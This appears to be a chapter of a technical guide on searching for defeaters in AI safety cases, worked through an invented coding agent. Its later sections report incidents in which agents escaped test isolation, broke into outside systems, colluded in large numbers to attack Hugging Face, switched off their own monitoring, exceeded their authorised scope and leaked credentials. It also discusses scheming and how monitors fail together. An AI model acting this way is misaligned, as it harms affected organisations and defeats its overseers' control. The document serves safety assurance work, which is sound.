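The hazard and operability study, a technique from chemical engineering, transfers fairly easily to AI agents. A team takes a diagram of the plant and applies a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", to every flow in it. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could block the pipe and what would happen next. For agent A, the diagram would show a person assigning a task, A calling a tool, the tool requesting approval from the permission system, and the tool writing to a repository. The table applies four guide words to the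 request for approval.

| Guide word | Deviation | Defeater for A's case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No | The permission system sends no answer | Unless the tool goes ahead when it gets no answer |
| More | One approval covers more than the task needs | Unless approval for a folder includes shared files inside it |
| Other than | The request names the wrong repository | Unless two repositories have the same name and the system checks the wrong one |
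| Late | The answer relies on old information | Unless the system uses yesterday's list of authorised repositories |

Many combinations will be harmless or make no sense, and the team can discard those in seconds. The guide words are useful because they make people ask about every arrow in the diagram, including the ones everybody trusts. They concern what the system might do, so they produce mostly rebutting defeaters and can't replace the walk through the argument. They also suit the tools and permissions around A better than A's own choices, because a flow in a pipe can vary in only a few ways, while nobody has a short list of the ways an agent's plan can go wrong.

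### Arguing the opposite

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this goal-oriented reasoning and doubt that the writers can correct for it on their own. They propose opponents tasked with finding gaps, and compare this to a court, where the prosecutor's bias offsets the defence lawyer's. The comparison holds only if both sides can see the evidence, so a challenger who gets the finished document but not the logs is in a weaker position than a prosecutor.

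A team can do some of this without opponents. Barrett and Fox's group recommend a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that its case has failed and looks for the most likely reason. A more demanding exercise is a counter-case, in which one person tries to write a convincing argument, with numbers, that A *will* exceed the bound.

Suppose that administrators move 40 repositories into network N during the 90 days, one at a time, and that anyone can change each one during its first day, until an overnight job sets its permissions. A does 20 tasks a day, so it does 800 of its 1,800 tasks while a repository is open. At 1 attempt per 200 tasks, it makes 4 attempts over those 800. If 1 attempt in 10 lands in the open repository, the company should expect 0.4 violations in 1,800 tasks, or 1 in 4,500, which is more than twice the bound.

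Most of these numbers are guesses, and the company might show that they are wrong. To do so, it has to find out how long new repositories stay open and how often A strays into them, which it might never have checked otherwise.

### Checklists and taxonomies

Analysts can also start from doubts that others have written down. Barrett and Fox's group drew up a checklist of 19 questions, in four categories, for arguments that a frontier model cannot give attackers significant help with cyberattacks.

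| Group | What the questions cover | An example from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning (4) | Invalid steps, circular arguments, shifting definitions, too little time for the remaining work | "Uplift", meaning the help that a model gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning in the higher claims than in the claims below them |
| Future-related uncertainty (6) | New attackers, new uses, rare or unpredictable events | The developer considers insiders, organised criminals and unskilled but persistent attackers |
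| Completeness uncertainty (3) | Interactions with other systems and with other safety cases | The developer checks that the assumptions in the AI system's case agree with those in the case for its infrastructure |
| Cognitive biases (6) | Confirmation bias, overconfidence, anchoring, groupthink and similar errors | The developer notices that a test task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one |

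Testers use tasks like the one in the last example as stand-ins for real attacks. A model that fails a very difficult task will look incapable of the attack, though it may still be able to carry it out.

The question about shifting definitions is useful for agent A. The bound defines a "task" as one instruction from a person. If the engineers who keep the log count each tool call as a task, and an instruction leads to 30 tool calls on average, then a logged violation rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 333 per instruction. A reader can find this error by comparing two documents.

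Other questions are less useful. A developer can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, without anyone finding a defeater. Barrett and Fox's group offer the list as something developers could use, but do not test whether it helps people search better.

Gohar and Hunter's group built their taxonomy from doubts that engineers had recorded. They searched two decades of papers for safety arguments that included defeaters and ended up with six from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two members of the group independently labelled each defeater and then agreed on seven categories. The taxonomy's examples all involve drones.

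| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone flew successfully before, so all its parts work |
| Contextual | Somebody has misconfigured the battery monitor, which gives false readings |
| Evidence validity | The tests that set the maximum wind speed included no turbulent winds |
| Requirements | The interference detector cannot detect new forms of wireless communication |
| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup |
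| Adversarial | Somebody deliberately jams the drone's communications |
| Uncertainty | A phenomenon that nobody foresaw makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

Six arguments are a small sample, and the categories overlap, as Gohar and Hunter's group acknowledge. For example, the misconfigured battery monitor is both a fault in the drone's operation and a reason to distrust the evidence about its battery. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, a study from York University in Canada, instead sorts everything that can weaken an assurance case into four kinds of uncertainty. It uses "defeater" only for flaws in the argument, so a battery that falls out in flight would not count.

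Gohar and Hunter's group also warn that analysts who rely on fixed categories may stop looking for anything new. The company would therefore do better to search for defeaters first, then sort them into the taxonomy's seven categories and look at the empty ones. If the adversarial category is empty, either the claim explicitly excludes deliberate misuse or the team forgot about it.

### Readers from outside the team

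Barrett and Fox's group set out an order for involving people in the search for defeaters. The organisation first forms a team with a mix of backgrounds, such as security, safety engineering and AI, which meets regularly to attack its own argument. Experts from the same organisation who did not help write the case then look for more defeaters, followed by third parties such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers. The team revises the case after each round so that outsiders do not waste time on gaps that insiders have already found.

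Their evidence for outside review is mostly anecdotal. In one example, reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant said they found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Each outsider should read the case alone and write a list of defeaters before seeing anyone else's list, including the company's. Readers who start with the company's list are likely to check the answers on it instead of looking for what it leaves out, and in a meeting the first doubt raised tends to set the direction for everybody else. Both are versions of the anchoring and groupthink on the checklist. The readers can meet afterwards to merge their lists and drop misunderstandings. Estimating how many defeaters every reader missed also requires the separate lists.

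### Language models as searchers

Language models can be used as an inexpensive additional way to search an argument for defeaters. Researchers have been testing how well this works since about 2023, but most of their results come from models that are now several generations old.

Gohar and Lutz ran the first experiment, with GPT-3.5. They told it to act as an expert safety analyst, gave it one claim at a time and asked for all the defeaters it could find, without providing examples or documents about the system. The claims came from the CERN case (61 claims, for which human analysts had recorded 103 defeaters) and from a fragment about a drone's battery (6 claims and 20 defeaters). Two of the researchers independently judged whether the model had found each human defeater completely, partially or not at all. In both cases it found more than half completely and more than a third partially.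 It missed 17 of the 123 (about 14 per cent), and many of these were doubts about unstated assumptions, like the one about the 10-megahertz signal.

When the researchers kept asking for more defeaters in the battery case, the model also produced five that they had not thought of but considered reasonable. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging outside interference. The model gave the example of bird attacks, which the researchers say happen quite often.

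These results are good for a model that saw only one sentence about the system at a time, but they measure only how many of the defeaters people had identified it also found. The researchers mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but don't count them. A safety engineer would want that count, because somebody has to read every suggestion.

Shahandashti and Sivakumar's group asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation. Two researchers rated its answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model did best on questions about the structure of the notation and worst on questions about the meaning of its elements. From this result, a company can conclude that the model can write a defeater in the correct form, but not that it can find one in a real argument.

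Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used GPT-4 to write defeaters for fragments of two industrial cases. It wrote 75 for an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and 97 for the CERN case. Two reviewers scored how well each defeater explained *what* the flaw was, *where* it was and *why* it mattered, giving 0 for a missing or unusable explanation, 1 for a generic one and 2 for a specific and reasonable one. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed these scores in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. The reviewers gave the same "why" score to only 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters (56 per cent), although one gave the top score to 55 and the other to 50.

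Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each score. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here p_e is about 57 per cent, so kappa is −0.02. Over the two systems and three parts of the score, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the scores are high, so it may exaggerate the disagreement a little. Even so, a company that asked one reviewer to pick out the good defeaters would get a list of about the same length from the other reviewer, with many different items on it.

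Rohlinger and his co-authors then trained a classifier to score defeaters, mainly using those that the two reviewers had scored alike, and tested it on those that the reviewers had scored differently. They report an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.84 when the classifier is compared with both reviewers together, and argue that the method reduces subjectivity. Compared with one reviewer at a time, the same version scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top score in about 92 per cent of the disputed ratings of "what" and "why", whereas the reviewers gave it in 55 and 68 per cent. Giving nearly every defeater the top score is consistent, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which ones to discard. None of these scores measure whether a defeater is true.

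Others have asked whether models should do this work at all. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), the NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman set out to see whether there was "any science behind the buzz". Rohlinger and his co-authors report Graydon's related finding that work on the subject redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions instead of flaws in reasoning. They infer from it that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues gave models the larger job of reviewing assurance cases, which they say nobody had tried before. They found that human reviewers were still needed.

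For agent A, the company could reasonably use a current model to look for more doubts about the argument after its own team and the outside readers have written their lists. The model might add a few like the one about the birds. An engineer who knows network N would have to check each suggestion, and the company shouldn't treat a long list from the model as evidence of a thorough search.

### Recording a defeater

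A doubt raised in a meeting is soon lost if nobody writes it down, and a vague note is not much better. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and turned them into a form with sections for what, why, who, when, where and how. The table shows the form filled in with invented entries for the doubt about new repositories from the counter-case.

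| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID, tag, type, version, date, status | A-017; "new repositories"; contextual; version 1; 1 October 2026; open |
| What: affected node | The claim that the barriers let through at most 1 attempt in 50 |
| What: description | Unless a repository stays open to changes for up to a day after administrators move it into network N |
| What: source | A counter-case by an engineer from another department |
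| Why: rationale | The permission tests covered only repositories that had been in N for weeks |
| Why: underlying assumptions | 1 attempt in 10 lands in the open repository |
| Why: severity | High; a rough estimate gives 1 violation in 4,500 tasks |
| Who | One network administrator and one software tester; no automated tools |
| When: trigger, frequency, phase | Administrators move a repository; about 40 times in 90 days; during operation |
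| Where: component, context | The permission system; the first day of each new repository |
| How: monitoring and mitigation | Open each new repository only after the overnight job has set its permissions |
| How: reliability and validity | Nobody has tested this change yet |
| How: limitations | Administrators can skip the step in an emergency |
| How: residual risks | Somebody may set a permission wrongly by hand later |
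| Comments | The administrator thinks that most new repositories are open for less than an hour |

The "why" entries make the doubt easier to settle because a reader can see that the estimate of 1 in 4,500 depends on an assumption about where A's attempts land, and can look for data on that assumption. The administrator's comment also helps, since if it is right, the estimate is far too high.

The status values that Gohar and Hunter's group suggest, "open", "mitigated" and "residual", do not match the three states of a defeater. One of their sample cards, for a circuit made of DNA, has the status "mitigated" but lists sensitivity to temperature and degraded chemicals among its residual risks. A reader who saw only the status might think the defeater had been eliminated. The company could keep the form but use "eliminated", "sustained" and "open", and record a residual doubt only when a named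 person has accepted it.

Filling in a card takes time, and Gohar and Hunter's group accept that a company will not achieve complete coverage at a reasonable cost. So far they have tried the cards on two case studies, a drone and the DNA circuit, and have not tested them with other users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", where a developer makes the case look robust by recording many minor defeaters and leaving out serious ones. A well-filled card does not prevent this, because it does not show which defeaters were left out. They suggest searching logs and failure histories automatically and bringing in third parties.

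### Deciding when to stop

No list of defeaters is known to be complete. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, which proposes using generative AI for the search, acknowledges that eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee finding every relevant defeater. A company could stop searching when a new reader adds nothing, but that could mean either that the list is nearly complete or that the reader has the same blind spots as earlier readers.

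Software inspectors can estimate how many defects they have missed with a method borrowed from biologists. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. Inspectors treat the defects that one person finds as the marked fish and check how many of them a second person also finds.

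Suppose that two reviewers read the case for agent A separately. The first finds 12 defeaters, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a success rate of one half. If that rate holds for all the defeaters, the 10 that the second reviewer found are about half of the total, so there are about 20. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the number in common,

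N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defeaters, and an estimated 4 or so are still missing. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the estimate needs only three numbers: the defects that only the first inspector found (here 6), those that only the second found (4) and those that both found (6).

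With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had 4 defeaters in common instead of 6, the formula would give a total of 30, including 12 that neither reviewer found. If they had 8 in common, it would give 15, including 1 that neither found. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that suitable results need at least four inspectors.

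The method also relies on several assumptions that are hard to meet in a search for defeaters. The reviewers must work independently. If they share a checklist or training, they will find the same defeaters, and the estimate will be too low. The argument must not change between the two readings. Somebody must decide when two defeaters are the same, which is difficult if one reviewer writes "the permissions may be wrong" and the other writes "new repositories stay open for a day".

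The most important assumption is that a reviewer is equally likely to find any of the defeaters. Suppose there are 30, of which 15 are obvious and 15 require knowledge that neither reviewer has. If each reviewer finds two-thirds of the obvious ones and none of the others, each will list 10, with about 6.7 in common. The formula then gives a total of 15, which is the number of obvious defeaters and only half the true total. An estimate of 4 missing defeaters is therefore a rough minimum, and it covers only the kind of defeaters that the reviewers could have found.

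No published work appears to use this method on defeaters. The numbers from the CERN case can't be used for it because the experts added six defeaters after seeing the finished argument, so their search was not independent. Two runs of the same language model would not be independent either.

A newer technique estimates how often an undiscovered problem will occur instead of how many there are. It counts the defects that turned up exactly once in n encounters and divides that count, s, by n. A defect that occurs with chance p in each encounter has a chance of n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of turning up exactly once, so s/n averages the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all the defects. The chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect averages the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller, so on average s/n slightly overestimates this risk. In simulations for *An Upper Bound on the Probability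 That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), s/n averaged 0.293 for samples of 25, while the true value averaged 0.277. The paper recommends testing until an upper bound on the risk, and not just the estimate, is below what the developer will tolerate.

The company could apply this to the trials of agent A. At 1 attempt per 200 tasks, 46,050 trial tasks would produce about 230 attempts at a forbidden change, and engineers could sort these by cause. If 7 of the causes occurred exactly once, the chance that the next attempt has an unseen cause would be about 7 in 230, or 3 per cent. This estimate would apply only to attempts in conditions like those of the trials. It would not help with flaws in the argument, such as a log that leaves out successful attempts, because those do not turn up at random in trial tasks.

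The company will have to stop searching at some point without knowing that its list is complete. It can record this as another defeater, "Unless there are defeaters that nobody has found", and attach the reviewers' separate lists and the estimate. A later reader can then judge how hard people looked.

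## Ways the system or its surroundings can break the bound

However long a company searches for defeaters, it should also compare its list with the ways AI agents have already gone past their limits. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Neither number is a rate, which would also require the number of tasks that went well, but a developer can no longer dismiss this kind of defeater as far-fetched.

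This section covers rebutting defeaters. The invented claim about agent A sets a rate, so a way of failing refutes the claim only if it happens often enough, alone or combined with others.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a similar claim for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss of more than 10 million dollars, over three months. Their case allots half of this, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice. It splits the rest equally between the agent's mistakes and scheming (covertly pursuing aims the company does not share). Each scenario must fall under exactly one heading so that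 the shares add up to the total. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

The company that runs A could divide its bound in the same way. If six ways of failing had equal shares, each would be allowed 1 failure in 60,000 tasks. To show a rate that low with 99 per cent confidence from failure-free runs alone, the company would need about 276,000 trial tasks for each way of failing. It is easier to make some of the failures impossible and keep most of the allowance for those that depend on A's behaviour.

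### A larger system than the one assessed

A company may test a model and then deploy it with extra parts, each of which may give A another route to a file. A reviewer could write this doubt as "Unless A, with the tools, memory and helper agents it has in network N, changes things that it could not change in the trials". Suppose that A breaks its limit in 1 task in 20,000 with the tools it had in the trials, and in another 1 in 12,000 through a tool added at deployment. The combined rate is 1 in 7,500, which is over the bound even though the trials measured the first rate correctly.

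A can also gain access through its memory, without anyone connecting it to a new system, for example if its notes from an earlier task contain a password. Splitting a job among several agents makes it harder to tell which one made a change. If A hands part of a job to a helper agent with wider permissions, the log may not list the helper's edits under A's name, but the company should still count them as A's.

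RobotCorp's case defines the agent as a combination of model version, scaffolding and permission set, and makes no claim about the model alone. The model's developer, Google DeepMind, had argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, but that argument relied on oversight inside Google that customers don't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues also record an open, high-severity defeater that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add abilities the tested model lacked.

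It is hard to find a public incident that an added tool or memory clearly caused, because companies publish little about how they set up their agents. Only 12 per cent of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with the exact model and version, and only 24 per cent came with a full account of the root cause.

To eliminate the defeater, the company would list every tool, memory setting, helper agent and account the deployed agent has, and show that the list matches the one from the trials. Some trials should start with a full memory. If the deployed agent has a tool that was missing from the trials, an engineer may be able to show that the tool cannot write anywhere new.

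### Wider permissions or weaker isolation

The agent can reach more than the case assumes even if it is exactly the one the company tested. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that its models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left the connection open.

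Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. These runs would therefore not have refuted a claim that at most 1 run in 10,000 would break into a real system. A missing barrier affects every run in its environment and no others, so the company that runs A could add a separate claim about the highest break-in rate in any one part of network N.

Anthropic also listed measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every path to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Only the first could have eliminated the defeater before any run started, while the others limit how long a gap stays open.

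For agent A, the defeater would be "Unless A can write to places that the permission list says it cannot". An engineer could test this by trying to write a harmless file to every repository and server not on A's list, using A's own account on the machine where A works. Reading the settings is not enough, since they may not do what their author thinks. If network N has 300 such places, the engineer can try them all, so this part of the case needs no sampling. The result goes out of date whenever somebody edits a permission, so the check has to run again every day, and on each new repository before A starts work.

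An agent can also have more access than its permissions show, because it may be able to read other accounts' credentials. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant whose project instructions pointed it to a file for one access token. The file also held production passwords and other credentials, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The story comes from a security firm, NordLayer, whose own product found the leak. Reading a password breaks none of A's limits, but A could then write wherever the password's owner can. The company therefore has to check the permissions on A's own account and search for every credential A can reach.

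### Many copies at once

The invented bound applies to each task, and the simplest test is to give one copy of A one task at a time. But the company may run twenty copies at once in network N, and those trials would then not address the doubt "Unless copies of A together do what a single copy does not".

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents communicated through a shared internal service whose design does not keep its users apart.

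According to METR, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. A test of one copy cannot reveal this behavior, since there is no other copy to use the information.

Sharing can also raise the expected rate of violations. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that, at some point in the 90 days, a copy of A comes across an unprotected server and changes something on it. If the copies share nothing, that is one violation, and the expected rate over 1,800 tasks is 0.05 ÷ 1,800, or 1 in 36,000. Now suppose the copy records the server in notes that all the copies read, and the others make changes there in 99 more tasks before anybody notices. The expected rate is then 100 times as high, or 1 in 360. The chance of a clean 90 days is 95 per cent in both cases, so a company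 looking back on one or two clean periods could not tell which case it was in.

Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. One copy of the agent may add a clean-up script, and another may later lengthen the list of folders the script applies to. A reviewer who saw each change alone would probably approve both. RobotCorp's case therefore includes an analysis of everything the agent has contributed. Barrett and colleagues propose testing this control with planted examples spread over two to five changes, but nobody has gathered that evidence, and they know of no standard precedent for the control.

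To eliminate the defeater completely, the company would have to show that no copy can leave anything where another copy will find it. That is nearly impossible for a coding agent, because copies working in the same repository can read each other's files. The company can close other channels, such as shared caches and notes, limit the number of copies, and run trials in which that many copies work on related tasks for days. It should also add the number of copies covered to the claim, which currently omits it.

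### Users who push the agent past its limit

People who use an agent usually want their work finished, and some will help it get around an obstacle. In the second case that TechRadar describes, a company's official connection kept an AI assistant out of internal documentation. An employee, who may only have wanted convenience, asked whether another form of access would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

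The matching defeater for A is "Unless a user gives A access or instructions that take it outside its repositories". Rare requests can use up the whole bound. If a user lends A a personal account in 1 of every 500 tasks, and A changes something off its list in 1 of every 10 such tasks, these tasks alone give a violation rate of 1 in 5,000. The permission system would record nothing unusual, because the user's account is allowed to make the change.

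Users may also unintentionally push an agent toward breaking its bound by setting a task that it cannot finish within its limits. METR found that the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those that had been given impossible tasks by mistake. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Zack Korman, the head of an AI security firm, as saying that the risk goes up "dramatically" when somebody gives an agent a long task with difficult goals and walks away. Korman sells protection, but his opinion fits METR's finding. For agent A, an impossible task might be fixing a bug whose cause lies in a library that A may not edit.

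An instruction may not keep an AI system within its bounds, even when the user has been careful. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes an October 9 disclosure by Anthropic that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* adds that the same disclosure described a model that submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a review of third-quarter incidents from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. The review concluded that prompt restrictions alone cannot reliably contain agents, and recommended stronger network isolation, narrow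 credentials, control over publishing software, and monitoring.

RobotCorp has the same weakness in its own rules. Only a policy currently forbids the agent from touching the safety case or the review process, so a breach might go undetected. The case also leaves deliberate misuse to a separate safety case. Barrett and colleagues questioned this separation after comparing their work with British guidance on insider threats. A person and an AI system can cause harm together, with or without the person's knowledge, and Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested their rule for assigning such mixed scenarios to one heading.

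The best evidence against this defeater is a mechanism that users cannot override, such as an account for A that cannot use anyone else's credentials and a list of repositories that only administrators can extend. The company would also need a record of what users in network N ask A to do, and trials that include tasks A cannot complete inside its repositories.

### Changes after the assessment

An update can invalidate an assessment even when it makes the agent better at its job. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become more capable at complex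 tasks.

The results for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the same two models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and got the opposite result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. In some tests Astra continued after the testers had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that awareness of being in a simulation could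 have influenced some of the behaviour.

Both results can be right, because an update may lower the violation rate for one kind of work and raise it for another. Suppose again that 1 in 20 of A's tasks involves moving code between repositories. Before an update, A breaks its limit in 1 in 2,000 of these tasks and 1 in 20,000 of the others, an average of about 1 in 13,800. The update halves the rate for the other tasks but multiplies the rate for moving code by five. The average rises to about 1 in 6,700, which is over the bound, although 19 out of 20 tasks have become safer. The company could not rely on the supplier's finding that the new model is better behaved and would need to repeat its trials on the mix of tasks in network N.

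New weights would void the invented claim rather than refute it. Unnoticed changes are more troublesome, and a reviewer could write them as "Unless the agent running on day 60 differs from the one that the company assessed". A supplier may update a tool that A uses over the network without renaming it, or an administrator may change a setting and forget to record it. Outsiders can also make such changes. The review that SC Media summarises includes malware, spread in May and June, that exploited configuration files associated with AI coding assistants.

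RobotCorp's claim covers every configuration the agent has during the three months, including those after updates. After any change to the model version, scaffolding or permissions, the agent may only propose code until it passes its checks again.

The company that runs A could eliminate the defeater by automatically comparing the running agent with a record of the assessed one before each task, and not starting A if they differ. This works for parts that the company hosts itself. If a supplier hosts a tool and does not reveal its version, the company has to replace the tool or leave the defeater open. News of incidents elsewhere may come too late to help, because the median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days in Manifold's ledger, and the claim about A lasts only 90.

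### Barriers that fail together

Writers of safety cases are tempted to multiply the failure rates of two barriers, as though each failed for its own reasons. Suppose that A's permission system lets through 1 forbidden attempt in 50, and that a monitor, which holds each change until it has checked it, misses 1 in 50. If the failures are independent, 1 attempt in 2,500 gets past both. But a single cause might defeat both barriers. If *p* is the failure rate of each barrier and *s* is the part of it that comes from a shared cause, the chance that both fail is roughly

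*s* + (*p* − *s*)².

With *p* at 0.02 and a tenth of the failures shared, *s* is 0.002 and the probability that both barriers fail is about 0.0023, or 1 in 430. Suppose that network N is more confusing than the trials and A attempts a forbidden change in 1 task out of 20. If the barriers were independent, the violation rate would be 1 in 50,000 tasks. With the shared cause, it is about 1 in 8,600, which is over the bound.

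Several layers of protection can fail together if they rest on the same assumption. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards it puts on released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do and believed that the environments contained them. When it turned out to be wrong about the internet connection, few other protections remained. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's models were also running under reduced safeguards when they got around their isolation in July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

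A shared supplier can also lead to a broken bound. According to the Associated Press timeline, the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other companies' systems all involved the testing firm Irregular. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three companies traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments. Because the companies used the same testing firm, their tests are not three independent checks on whether such environments are sealed.

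A barrier may also depend on the agent it guards against. According to *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, on the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, OpenAI reported in October that agents on two internal coding tasks had switched off or disrupted the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. RobotCorp's case has a less obvious version of this problem. It relies on several automatic tools that are supposed to miss different faults, but if the agent helped write them, they may all miss the same ones. Barrett and colleagues would count only the tools the agent had not worked on.

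A monitor can also detect a violation too late to prevent it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The claim about A uses the words "changes anything", so a forbidden change counts as a violation even if a monitor reverses it a minute later. The company has to make the monitor hold changes until it has checked them, as in the calculation above, or exclude quickly reversed changes from the claim.

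For agent A, the defeater might read "Unless whatever defeats the permission system also defeats the monitor". To test it, engineers could plant 1,000 forbidden changes and record which barrier misses each one. If each barrier misses 20 and the failures are independent, about 0.4 changes should get past both. If 5 do, the joint failure rate is 1 in 200, which is 12.5 times the rate the company would get by multiplying the two barriers' failure rates. The planted changes reveal only the shared causes present during the test, so the engineers also need to write down what each barrier relies on. If the monitor and the permission system read the same list of authorised repositories, one wrong entry defeats both, and the test would miss this unless somebody planted a wrong entry.

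### The defeaters for agent A

The table applies these defeaters to the running example. All the entries are invented.

| Defeater | Part of the claim attacked | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unless a tool or helper agent that was missing from the trials lets A change files off its list | "agent A (fixed weights, tools and memory settings)" | A match between the deployed and tested agents, item by item; trials that start with weeks of memory |
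| Unless A can write to a place that the permission list says it cannot | "outside its authorised repositories" | Harmless test writes from A's own account to every place off the list, repeated daily |
| Unless A finds a password that gives it another account's permissions | "outside its authorised repositories" | A search for every credential that A can read |
| Unless one copy of A finds an unprotected server and the other copies then use it | "per task" | A list of every place the copies share; trials with as many copies as the company will run |
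| Unless a user lends A a personal account to finish a job | "in network N" | Proof that A cannot use other people's credentials; records of what users ask for; trials with tasks that A cannot finish inside its list |
| Unless a supplier, administrator or outsider changes a tool or setting without anyone noticing | "for 90 days" | An automatic comparison with the assessed agent before every task |
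| Unless one wrong entry in the list of authorised repositories defeats both the permission system and the monitor | "at most 1 in 10,000" | Planted forbidden changes and planted wrong entries, with a count of those that get past both barriers |
| Unless the monitor reverses forbidden changes only after A has made them | "changes anything" | Tests showing that the monitor holds each change until it has checked it |

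## Ways the tests can mislead

Agent A could stay within its bound for all 90 days even if the company's argument for the bound is worthless. Most of that argument rests on tests, and A can pass a test for reasons unrelated to its safety. Doubts about tests are therefore undermining or undercutting defeaters.

### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test an existing model for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as not releasing it. If it fails, the developer assumes the model is unlikely to be dangerous.

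Success on a test is strong evidence that a model can do the task, at least under the test's conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it can also result from weak elicitation, a faulty grader or the model holding back.

Suppose testers think beforehand that a model is as likely as not to have some capability. Let *e* be the chance that their test would bring the capability out if the model had it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the capability anyway is

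(1 − *e*) / (2 − *e*).

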